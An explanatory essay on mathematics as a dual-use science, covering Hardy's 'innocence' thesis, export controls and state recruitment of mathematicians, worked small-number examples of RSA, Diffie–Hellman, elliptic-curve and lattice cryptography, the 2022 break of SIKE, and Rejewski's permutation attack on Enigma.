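# Mathematics as a dual-use science: cryptography, defence and mathematicians' work for the state

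## What makes mathematics dual-use?

Dual-use mathematics serves both civilian purposes and military or intelligence ones. Since the First World War, governments have used it for codes, weapons and economic analysis, and much of the same work has gone into banking, medicine and engineering. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy made the best-known denial that higher mathematics is dual-use. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that no one had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity", and he thought it very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

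Hardy's claim depended on dividing mathematics into two kinds. "Trivial" mathematics meant school mathematics and whatever else a good engineer needs, and Hardy granted that gunnery experts and aircraft designers could not work without it. "Real" mathematics had lasting beauty and almost no practical effect, and he included number theory, modern algebra and even quantum mechanics in it. Ballistics was an awkward case because it had been developed for war and demanded elaborate technique, but Hardy excluded it from real mathematics as ugly and dull. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls this position a thesis of innocence.

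Public-key cryptography proved Hardy wrong about number theory in the 1970s. It uses a public key and a matching private key that is too hard to compute from the public one. Most public-key systems came to depend on the difficulty of factoring large whole numbers or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Intelligence agencies now both rely on such systems and try to break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards used worldwide, based its public-key standards on these two problems until it turned to methods meant to resist quantum computers.

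### Two senses of the term

Before 2001, people mostly used "dual-use" in a strategic sense, for technologies with both civil and military uses, usually in export-control agreements. One contribution to *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) traces a newer, moral sense, which contrasts benign and malign uses, to an experiment in which Australian researchers inadvertently made a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. Both senses are now used, often in the same document. The European Union's regulation, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. It also requires a licence to export surveillance tools that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression, a test of harm that applies even if no army is involved.

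Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns against the habit of treating civilian use as good and military use as bad. Digital contact tracing was a public-health tool, yet it raised fears of long-term surveillance. Military use can also be beneficial, as when an army treats its soldiers for post-traumatic stress.

An eighteenth-century theorem of Leonhard Euler shows how both senses apply to mathematics. For a whole number *n*, *k* is the count of numbers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n* apart from 1. If *a* is one of those numbers, then *a*ᵏ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 10, *k* is 4 (the numbers are 1, 3, 7 and 9), and 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 1. RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, relies on this theorem to guarantee that the private key undoes what the public key did.

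A shop that takes card payments through RSA uses Euler's theorem for a civilian, protective purpose. A navy that authenticates its orders with RSA also uses the theorem protectively, but for a military purpose. Harmful uses can be civilian too, as when a gang encrypts a hospital's files and sells back the key, or military, as when an army uses RSA to hide its preparations for a massacre. Civilian and military uses routinely overlap. According to NIST, cryptography was largely the business of military and intelligence organisations until the early 1970s; today NIST's standards and guidelines help protect top-secret government data as well as mobile phones and cash machines.

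Whether a use is protective or harmful may depend entirely on who the parties are. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a course at Cambridge, describes an exercise in which students learn that Alice and Bob are exchanging encrypted messages and that some mathematics shows how an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. Asked whom they should tell, the students at first want to warn Alice and Bob. They switch to helping Eve when they hear that she works for a police agency investigating a crime, and switch back when they learn that the agency belongs to a country with a questionable human-rights record and that the suspects may be political dissidents. The mathematics is the same in each case, so a reviewer who has only the paper can judge what a result makes possible but has much less basis for judging whether it will do harm.

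Data that an agency has already collected can also become more dangerous as techniques change. Chiodo points out that in 2013 no one could have read everything a large intelligence agency stored, whereas language models can now read it and draw inferences from it.

### How a theorem differs from a centrifuge or a pathogen

Most controls on dual-use goods developed around physical objects. Centrifuges for enriching uranium need special materials, precise manufacture and a building to house them, and inspectors can count them. Accordingly, nuclear materials, facilities and equipment come first on the EU's list of controlled items. A pathogen is harder to contain because it reproduces, but anyone who wants it still needs a sample or a laboratory able to make one. Whoever holds a sample can also lock it up or destroy it.

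A theorem can be copied at no cost, and the first owner loses nothing. Its proof uses no scarce material that a government could guard or count. Publication is also irreversible in a way that the sale of a machine is not, because readers keep their copies and their understanding of a paper even if a journal retracts it.

Another weakness of secrecy is that other people can find the same result. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography. Academics in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, reached the same ideas and began to publish them in 1976. GCHQ's silence delayed public knowledge by a few years at most. The length of such a delay presumably depends on how many capable people are looking, and a result in a neglected area of mathematics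 might stay secret for decades.

Mathematics differs from biology as a dual-use science mainly in what it takes to put published knowledge to use. The US National Institutes of Health define "dual use research of concern" to include knowledge and information as well as products, according to *The Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology, and a published genetic sequence is as easy to copy as a proof. But turning a sequence into a disease takes laboratory work with living material, while breaking codes with a known method may take only a computer, though sometimes a very large one.

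### What a government can control

The size of that computer can determine who benefits from a piece of public mathematics. Chiodo's example is an attack on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. The exchange uses a large prime number, and the best general attack, the number field sieve, has long been public. Nearly all the computation in the attack depends only on the prime. Since generating a suitable prime takes a few moments, many developers had built the same few primes into their software. An attacker could do the heavy computation once for a popular prime and then break individual connections with little further computation.

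In 2015 a team of computer security researchers worked out how much computing time this would take. Chiodo gives their figures for primes of three sizes in core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year.

| Size of the prime | One-off calculation | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits (about 155 digits) | about 10 core-years | The researchers themselves, in a little over a week |
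| 768 bits | 36,500 core-years | A team with academic computing resources |
| 1,024 bits | 45 million core-years | A state, in under a year, with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars |

Once the researchers had finished the 512-bit calculation, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. The theory is the same in every row of the table, but the money and computing power required differ. The researchers suggested that the US National Security Agency had carried out the 1,024-bit calculation. The NSA, part of the Department of War, breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications. Leaked documents fit the suggestion, as they describe large-scale decryption of supposedly private network traffic and budget rises of about $100 million in each of two codebreaking programmes. This evidence is circumstantial, but it establishes that the agency could have afforded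 the attack and makes it plausible that the agency carried it out.

The computation is expensive, but its results are easy to copy, so computing power stops being a barrier once someone has finished it. Chiodo estimates that the results for a 1,024-bit prime would fill a little over six terabytes, which fits on a couple of portable drives. Intelligence agencies do lose things of this kind. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released some of the NSA's hacking tools, and criminals used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files of hospitals and companies around the world and demanded payment. Chiodo describes such tools as "hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost".

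Data is another constraint. Anyone can study the number field sieve, but a method of reading encrypted traffic is of little use without traffic to read, and very few people have access to the cables that carry it. Documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described GCHQ tapping transatlantic fibre-optic cables.

Export law mostly leaves theorems alone and controls the engineering that turns them into working systems. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of controls on dual-use goods, sets out the thresholds in *Key Length*. One category covers cryptographic products whose security depends on factoring integers of more than 512 bits, on discrete logarithms in a finite field of more than 512 bits, or on discrete logarithms in other groups, such as elliptic curves, of more than 112 bits. Problems from number theory, which Hardy considered harmless,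 are therefore named in a list of strategic goods. The list covers products, however, and published information is exempt, except for encryption code, as the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain. Under the 2018 edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, even published encryption software remained controlled unless it was publicly available and its source code met further conditions. Global Affairs Canada likewise exempts basic scientific research and technology in the public domain from its dual-use controls.

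Governments can also attach conditions to people and money. The US exemption for research, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, explicitly mentions mathematics. It covers work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided that they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The work stays exempt if a sponsor briefly delays publication to check for patentable material, but a contract that lets the government withhold permission to publish removes the exemption until the government lifts the restriction. A state cannot withdraw a theorem that is already published, but it can fund new work on terms that give it a say over publication, if the mathematician agrees to them.

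### Three routes from mathematics to state power

The most visible route is direct commission, in which a government pays for mathematics that it wants. Ballistics reached armies this way. A more unusual current case is the commissioning of pure mathematics by DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds breakthrough technologies for national security and had a budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025) invited proposals for an AI "co-author" that would help mathematicians break hard problems into smaller lemmas and prove them. The programme, Exponentiating Mathematics, aims to speed up progress in pure mathematics as a whole, and DARPA does not specify which theorems it hopes to get. Its stated reasons are that mathematics is a source of technological innovation and surprise, and that the United States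 should keep its technological lead. Cryptography comes first among the fields that it expects to benefit. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has signed a $5 million contract under the programme for a team that includes the mathematician Terence Tao.

States also use work that mathematicians originally did for its own sake. RSA relies on a theorem that Euler proved about two centuries earlier. No government had a contract with Euler through which it could have steered this work, and no official could have foreseen the application. Hardy understood number theory as well as anyone of his time, yet he did not foresee its use a few decades later, although he remarked that matrices and groups had unexpectedly become important in physics. His mistake is a reason to doubt any scheme that asks experts to sort pure mathematics into sensitive and safe work in advance.

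Recruitment works differently, because the state hires trained people and can set them to work on problems they never met at university. On its *Mathematical Sciences* careers page, the U.S. Intelligence Community asks for people versed in at least one of several subjects, including number theory, group theory and finite field theory. Chiodo reports that the NSA employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, and a British member of parliament, in PoliticsHome's *Modern life is rooted in mathematical science* (2025), counts GCHQ among the biggest employers of mathematicians in the UK. Hardy held that pure mathematics was on the whole more useful than applied, because technique is what counts in practice and students learn it mainly through pure mathematics. If he was right, a defence ministry gains from a university algebra course even if none of its theorems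 ever has a military use.

The recruits work on much more than codes. Emma Bowley, a mathematician at the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives a personal account in *Mathematics for Defence* (2026), published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. Statisticians design the tests that establish, to a stated level of confidence, whether body armour will protect its wearer. Operational researchers, who use mathematics and data to improve decisions, model how far vehicles can travel on the fuel available and what a procurement choice will cost. Others work on radar, satellite navigation and the correction of errors in radio messages. Bowley expects demand to grow with AI, partly because military problems are often too unusual to supply the large amounts of training data that commercial systems use, and partly because forces in the field cannot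 rely on a connection to a data centre. Hardy would have called much of this work trivial mathematics, and he never disputed that the military had an interest in mathematics of that kind.

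## Why does encryption depend on higher mathematics?

Two people who already share a secret key can encrypt their messages with little higher mathematics. The usual method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the key to scramble blocks of data repeatedly, and the recipient reverses the scrambling with the same key. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, the mathematics consultant John D. Cook (2026) writes that such methods have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics", which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit.

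Sharing the key is the difficult part. A customer and an online shop have never met, and a key sent from one to the other passes through many strangers' machines. Public-key cryptography solves this problem, but it needs an operation that anyone can carry out and only the holder of a secret can reverse. Scrambling data thoroughly can make an operation hard for everybody to reverse, including the intended recipient. To let one chosen person reverse it, designers have turned to number theory and geometry, where a theorem can guarantee that the secret will work. Attackers can also study the mathematical structure behind the theorem for weaknesses.

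### Remainders and RSA

Most public-key systems use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock works modulo 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Multiplication and powers work in the same way, and a computer can take the remainder after every step, so the numbers never grow large. Powers are quick to compute, but the remainders follow no visible pattern, which makes it hard to work backwards.

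Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but every step can be illustrated with small ones. Alice makes her keys as follows.

1. She picks two primes, *p* = 61 and *q* = 53, and multiplies them to get *n* = 3,233.
2. She computes (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3,120. This is the count *k* in Euler's theorem.
3. She picks *e* = 17, which shares no factor with 3,120, and publishes *n* and *e* as her public key.
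4. She looks for a number *d* such that 17 × *d* leaves remainder 1 modulo 3,120. Euclid's method for finding common divisors gives 2 × 3,120 − 367 × 17 = 1, so −367 will do, and adding 3,120 turns it into *d* = 2,753. This is her private key.

Bob wants to send Alice the number 65. He raises it to the power 17 modulo 3,233, mostly by squaring: 65² leaves a remainder of 992, 65⁴ leaves 1,232, 65⁸ leaves 1,547 and 65¹⁶ leaves 789. Multiplying 789 by 65 gives 2,790, again modulo 3,233, and he sends that. Alice raises 2,790 to the power 2,753 with the same modulus, which takes eleven squarings and four other multiplications, and gets 65.

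She has in effect raised 65 to the power 17 × 2,753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3,120 + 1. By Euler's theorem 65³¹²⁰ leaves remainder 1, so fifteen such blocks multiply to 1 and a single 65 remains. (The theorem covers only messages that share no factor with *n*, but a short separate argument deals with the rest.)

Eve, listening in, knows 3,233, 17 and 2,790. If she can factor 3,233, she can repeat steps 2 and 4 and obtain the private key. For a number this small, she only has to try the sixteen primes up to 53. Finding 3,120 is no easier than factoring, because with it she could work out that *p* + *q* = 3,233 − 3,120 + 1 = 114, and the only two numbers with sum 114 and product 3,233 are 61 and 53. Anyone who learns *d* can also factor *n* quickly. But nobody has shown that Eve needs *d* to read a message, and there may be some other way to undo a seventeenth power.

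Real systems mix random padding into each message before encrypting it. Without padding, 65 would always become 2,790, and Eve could encrypt every likely message with the public key until one matched.

### Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves

RSA is used to send a message, while the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 gives Alice and Bob a shared secret that they can then use as a key for AES. Suppose they agree openly on the prime 29 and the base 2. Alice secretly picks 5 and sends the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 29, which is 3. Bob secretly picks 12 and sends the remainder for 2¹², which is 7. Alice raises 7 to the power 5, Bob raises 3 to the power 12, and both get remainder 16, because both have computed 2⁶⁰. Eve, who is eavesdropping, has seen 3 and 7. The obvious way for her to reach 16 is to find which power of 2 leaves remainder 3, which is the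 discrete logarithm problem. With a prime of 900 digits, she cannot try every power.

The exchange needs a group, which is a collection of things, not necessarily numbers, that one can combine and un-combine by consistent rules. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently suggested using the points of an elliptic curve, which are the solutions of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2. One adds two points by drawing the line through them, finding where it meets the curve a third time, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis. To double a point, one uses the tangent at that point. The formulas for these steps use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so they also work with remainders modulo a prime. These remainders form a finite field, over which the curve becomes a finite set of separate points.

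Modulo 17, this curve has 19 points, including an extra "point at infinity" that acts as zero. One of them is *G* = (5, 1). The tangent at *G* has slope (3 × 5² + 2) / (2 × 1), or 77/2, which is 13 modulo 17 because 2 × 13 and 77 both leave remainder 9. The *x*-coordinate of 2*G* is 13² − 2 × 5 = 159, or 6 modulo 17, and the *y*-coordinate is 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14, or 3 modulo 17. So 2*G* = (6, 3). If Alice's secret is 3 and Bob's is 7, she sends 3*G* = (10, 6) and he sends 7*G* = (0, 6). Each multiplies the other's point by their own secret and gets 21*G*, which equals 2*G* = (6, 3) because 19*G* is zero. To find Alice's secret, Eve has to work out how many copies of *G* add up to (10, 6).

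### Why RSA keys are longer

Cryptographers measure a system's security in bits. With *n* bits of security, the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. Cook estimates in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) that a brute-force attack on a system with 128 bits of security would use enough energy to boil all the water on earth.

A typical 256-bit elliptic curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, but an attacker can do far better than try 2²⁵⁶ multipliers. Suppose that Alice has published *Q* = *xG* and Eve wants *x*. John Pollard's "rho" method from the 1970s computes points of the form *uG* + *vQ*, with *u* and *v* known, until two coincide. If *uG* + *vQ* = *u′G* + *v′Q*, Eve can solve for *x* with a single division. On a curve with *N* points, she can expect a coincidence after about √*N* steps, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an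 even chance of a shared birthday among 365 days. The square root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2¹²⁸, so cryptographers rated a 256-bit curve at about 128 bits of security.

In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that no generic method, one that only adds and compares points, can do substantially better. A faster attack has to exploit something particular to elliptic curves. Cook reports rumours in December 2026 that someone has found such an attack.

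RSA has long had an attack of this specialised kind. The attacker looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder modulo *n*. For Alice's key, 57² = 3,249, which is 16 more than 3,233, and 16 is 4². Hence 3,233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. Such a pair is rarely this easy to find when *n* is large, so sieving methods construct one. They collect many squares whose remainders have only small prime factors, then choose some whose remainders, multiplied together, contain every prime an even number of times. The product of those remainders is then a square, as is the product of the chosen squares. The number field sieve runs this search in number systems enlarged with the roots of polynomials, where the numbers to be factored are smaller and so more likely to have only small prime factors.

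Because of the number field sieve, RSA's security rating grows much more slowly than its key length. Doubling an elliptic-curve key from 256 to 512 bits doubles its security rating, whereas doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits raises the exponent in the sieve's estimated running time by only about a third. According to Wang (2026), *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to match a 256-bit curve, twelve times the length. To match a 384-bit curve, which has a security rating of 192 bits, RSA would need 7,680 bits. The sieve also works on discrete logarithms modulo a prime, so the original form of Diffie–Hellman needs moduli as long as RSA's. The sieve fails on well-chosen elliptic curves because their points do not break up into small primes as whole numbers do. The shorter keys these curves allow save time and bandwidth on phones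 and smart cards.

### What nobody has proved

Mathematicians have proved Euler's theorem and the fact that Alice's private key recovers Bob's message, but no one has proved that Eve cannot efficiently factor *n*, compute discrete logarithms, or solve the lattice problems on which the newer standards depend. One of the central questions of computer science is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of finding them. Factoring has quickly checkable answers, so a proof that no quick method exists for it would also prove that P and NP differ. Even if they do differ, factoring could still be easy.

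Confidence in these systems comes from decades of failed attacks. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) calls the assumptions behind them "shaky", which seems too strong for factoring, a problem that mathematicians studied long before it had any use in cryptography. But failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1977 *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public as a cipher that would take millions of years to break, and printed a challenge with a 129-digit *n*. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months, using faster computers and the quadratic sieve, a relative of the number field sieve invented after the challenge was published. RSA survived because its users could move to longer keys. Also in 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer would factor whole numbers and compute discrete logarithms easily, and a modest increase in key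 length would not prevent this.

Conjectures about hardness can also be false. In October 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had supported many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each, grows exponentially with *n*. The disproof leaves P versus NP open. Other researchers soon used the disproof to derive theoretically faster methods for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. Satoru Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), worked through one of them for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, and found that a single stage would take far more computation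 than Pollard's whole attack. An asymptotic result describes what happens as keys grow without limit, so a key of a given size may be no easier to break.

### Lattices and learning with errors

Post-quantum cryptography needs problems that Shor's method doesn't help solve, and most of the current standards use problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. The problem is to find the grid point nearest to some other point in space. This is easy on a sheet of paper, but in hundreds of dimensions, with a badly skewed set of vectors to describe the grid, every known method takes an impractical amount of time.

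Oded Regev turned this into a convenient basis for encryption in 2005 with a problem called learning with errors. Alice picks a secret list of numbers and publishes equations about it that are slightly wrong. Suppose that her secret is (3, 5) and she works modulo 17. She might publish:

- 4*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ ≈ 14 (the exact value is 13)
- 2*s*₁ + 9*s*₂ ≈ 16 (the exact value is 0, and 16 is one less than 0 modulo 17)
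- 5*s*₁ + *s*₂ ≈ 3 (this one happens to be exact)

If every equation were exact, Eve could find the secret with school algebra. When she treats the first two as exact, she gets (13, 14), which is far from the secret (3, 5) and gives 11 instead of 3 in the third equation. Errors of a single unit have made her answer badly wrong, and with hundreds of unknowns each step of the algebra would amplify them further.

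Bob can still use the equations to send Alice one bit. He adds some of them together, say the first and third, to get 9*s*₁ + 8*s*₂ ≈ 0. To send a 0 he leaves the right-hand side alone, and to send a 1 he adds 8, about half the modulus. He sends Alice the coefficients 9 and 8 along with the right-hand side, here 8. Alice puts in her secret and finds that 9 × 3 + 8 × 5 is 16 modulo 17. She subtracts this from 8 and gets −8, which is 9 modulo 17. The small errors in the equations have shifted the result from 8 to 9, but it is still much closer to 8 than to 0, so she knows the bit was 1.

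Each possible secret produces its own exact list of right-hand sides, and these lists, repeated at intervals of the modulus, form a lattice. Alice's published list lies close to one point of this lattice, and Eve has to find which. Regev proved that a method for solving typical cases of learning with errors would yield a quantum method for solving the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. This is a stronger guarantee than RSA has, since there is no similar proof that a typical RSA key is as hard to break as the hardest one. The guarantee is still conditional, because nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard.

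NIST's two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that prove who sent a message. Both use *module lattices*, in which polynomials with 256 coefficients take the place of single numbers. Each polynomial represents a 256-by-256 block of numbers, which makes keys shorter and calculations faster but gives the lattice extra structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings. An attack on module lattices that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 exploits the structure, although it would need a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest keys.

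### How a theorem from 1997 broke SIKE

Lattice problems were one of several families of problems used in the competition NIST launched in 2017, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) recounts. Another candidate, SIKE, used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve addition of points. SIKE was a version of SIDH, a key exchange David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011, and one of its advantages was its small keys. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had posted a program that recovered its secret keys.

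SIDH can be pictured as two secret walks through a vast network in which each junction is an elliptic curve and each road is an isogeny. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve, but she takes roads of degree 2 and he takes roads of degree 3. Each keeps the route secret and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then makes a matching walk from the other's published curve, and both arrive at essentially the same curve. To make this second walk possible, they must also publish where their isogenies send certain agreed points.

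Those extra points had worried experts for years. In 2017, Christophe Petit showed how to exploit them when Alice's and Bob's walks had very unequal lengths, but this did not affect SIKE. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best general attack then known took about as many steps as the fourth root of *p*, the prime that defines the network. For SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed to NIST, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

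The missing idea was in a paper that the number theorist Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. It concerned abelian surfaces, the two-dimensional counterparts of elliptic curves. Some of these surfaces are products of two elliptic curves, and others are not. Gluing the two curves of a product together along matching points makes a new surface, which is almost never a product itself. Kani worked out exactly when it is. The matching has to come from an isogeny whose degree is obtained by multiplying two numbers that add up to the order of the matched points, and the isogeny's kernel, the set of points it sends to zero, has to divide into two parts in a particular way.

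Castryck and Decru saw that they could arrange this. Bob's isogeny has degree 3ᵇ, and the points he publishes have order 2ᵃ, which in SIKE is roughly the same size. If an attacker adds an isogeny of degree 2ᵃ − 3ᵇ, the two degrees sum to 2ᵃ, as Kani's theorem requires. Castryck's talk *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022) sets out the procedure, which is simplified below.

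1. Guess Bob's next turning. There are usually only three possibilities.
2. From the curve to which the guess leads, build the extra isogeny, with its degree adjusted for the part of the walk that remains. SIKE's starting curve had an unusual symmetry that made this easy whenever the required degree could be written as a suitable sum of two squares.
3. Glue the resulting curve to Bob's public curve along the published points, and follow a chain of maps from surface to surface, using formulas that go back to Friedrich Richelot in the nineteenth century.
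4. Check whether the last surface splits into two elliptic curves. The test is whether a certain determinant equals zero.

Kani's theorem guarantees the split if the guess was right, and a split after a wrong guess is extremely unlikely. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, counts the two kinds of surface, which puts the probability at about 10/*p*, or less than one in 10¹²⁹ for SIKEp434. That part of the argument is heuristic, but the program's success supports it.

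The attack is fast because it confirms Bob's secret one digit at a time, as if a faulty combination lock clicked at every correct digit. In SIKEp434, the secret has 137 digits in base 3, which allows about 10⁶⁵ keys. Sutherland estimates that the attacker needs only about 300 chains of maps to find the right one.

On 30 July, a user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted the first timings to NIST's public mailing list in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, copying them from the preprint. By October, Castryck had much faster times. All the timings are for a single processor core.

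| Version of SIKE | NIST security level | Time in July 2022 | Time in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes | about 1 hour |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes | about 3 hours |

NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* points out that Level 1 is supposed to be about as strong as AES with a 128-bit key. Other researchers rewrote the attack program with better algorithms and cut the time to break SIKEp434 to 22 seconds. Larger keys had kept RSA secure, but they did not help here because the attack's running time grew so slowly with key size.

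Jao replied on the mailing list within 15 minutes. He called the result legitimate and "very impressive", and said that starting from a random curve, without the convenient symmetry, might repair the scheme. He also warned that attacks only improve. Less than two weeks later, Damien Robert showed in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (2022) that a random starting curve would not help. His method replaced the sum of two squares with a sum of four. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had proved in 1770 that every positive whole number is such a sum, so the extra map always exists, but the method has to work in eight dimensions instead of two.

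SIDH had survived eleven years of public study, including several in a competition that invited attacks. The theorem used to break it had been in print the whole time, in a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew. The number of failed attacks on a system is therefore weak evidence of its security unless we know roughly which mathematics the attackers tried. The case also helps to explain why a codebreaking agency would employ pure mathematicians whose subjects have no obvious connection with codes.

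### The same work as attack and defence

Castryck and Decru's program takes a public key and returns the private one. It can be used as a weapon, because anyone who had recorded a conversation protected by SIKE alone could use it to read that conversation. It also removed an insecure design from the competition before NIST could standardise it. US federal agencies must use NIST's standards, and many other governments adopt them, according to NIST's *Post-quantum cryptography*. If an intelligence service had found the attack first and kept it secret, people might have gone on to use SIKE for traffic that the service could read. Because Castryck and Decru published the attack, defenders learned of the flaw in time to choose another design.

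Secrecy would probably not have lasted long, because a second group independently found a similar attack at about the same time and described it in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. However, one member of that group had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project.

The attackers' intentions don't make it any clearer which kind of work this was. Castryck traced the attack to an idea Decru had two years earlier for building a new cryptographic tool, and told his audience that "destruction was never the intention". Researchers have since returned to building tools. *POKEx* (2026) measures the performance of POKE, a key exchange built with the higher-dimensional maps from the attack. The attack does not work on another isogeny scheme, the signature system SQIsign, because it does not publish the extra points. SQIsign's designers have since rebuilt it around two-dimensional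 isogenies, which made it much faster. In May 2026, NIST (2026) kept it among nine candidates for a further signature standard.

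## How did mathematicians break codes in the Second World War?

In 1932, ninety years before the attack on SIKE, Marian Rejewski of the Polish Cipher Bureau used pure mathematics to work out the wiring of Enigma, the German armed forces' main cipher machine. His method relied on the theory of permutations, a part of nineteenth-century algebra. Until then, codebreakers had relied mainly on letter counts and a knowledge of languages, and Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup (2003), in *Mathematics and War*, treat the Polish attack as the first to use group theory. Hardy could not have known about this work when, in 1940, he still placed modern algebra among the subjects with almost no practical effect.

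### How Enigma worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with 26 lamps behind the keys. Pressing a key sent current through the machine and lit the lamp of the cipher letter. The current first went through a plugboard, where cables swapped some letters in pairs (six pairs in the early 1930s). It then crossed three rotors, which were wheels with 26 irregularly crossed wires inside. A reflector sent it back through the rotors and the plugboard by another route. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every key press, so the substitution changed with each letter. The other two rotors moved much less often, so Rejewski could usually treat them as fixed.

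Because the reflector joined its contacts in pairs, the machine swapped letters in pairs. If it turned *a* into *q*, it turned *q* into *a* at the same setting, so the recipient could decipher a message by typing it into a machine with that setting. For the same reason, no letter could be enciphered as itself.

Rejewski attacked a repetition in the procedure that army operators used until September 1938. Every operator in a network began from the same secret rotor position each day. For each message, the operator chose three letters, the message key, and typed them twice so that the recipient could check for errors caused by poor radio reception. He sent the six resulting letters, turned his rotors to the message key and enciphered the text.

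### Rejewski's cycles

In *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, Rejewski (1980) uses the letters *A* to *F* for the machine's substitutions at the first six positions of the day. All six were unknown, but each consisted of 13 swaps. The first and fourth letters of every message were the same letter of the message key, enciphered by *A* and *D* respectively.

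Suppose that a message begins *dmq vbn*. *A* has turned some unknown letter *x* into *d*, and *D* has turned *x* into *v*. Since *A* only swaps letters, it also turns *d* back into *x*. Applying *A* and then *D* therefore takes *d* to *x* and *x* to *v*. Rejewski could read off this combined step, the product *AD*, without knowing *A*, *D* or *x*. Two more messages, beginning *von puy* and *puc fmq*, show that *AD* takes *v* to *p* and *p* to *f*, which makes the chain *d, v, p, f*. About 80 messages from one day were usually enough to complete the chains for *AD*, and likewise for *BE* and *CF*. One day's traffic gave:

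- *AD* = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)
- *BE* = (blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)(axt)(cgy)(d)(k)
- *CF* = (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)

Each bracket is a cycle, in which every letter goes to the next and the last goes back to the first. The cycle lengths come in pairs, and Rejewski proved that this always happens when both permutations consist only of swaps. An example with six letters, numbered 1 to 6, shows why. Let *A* swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and let *D* swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 1. Applying *A* and then *D* takes 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 back to 1. It also takes 2 to 6, 6 to 4 and 4 back to 2. This gives two cycles of length three, (1 3 5) and (2 6 4). Any two letters that *A* swaps lie in different cycles of the same length, and the two cycles run in opposite directions.

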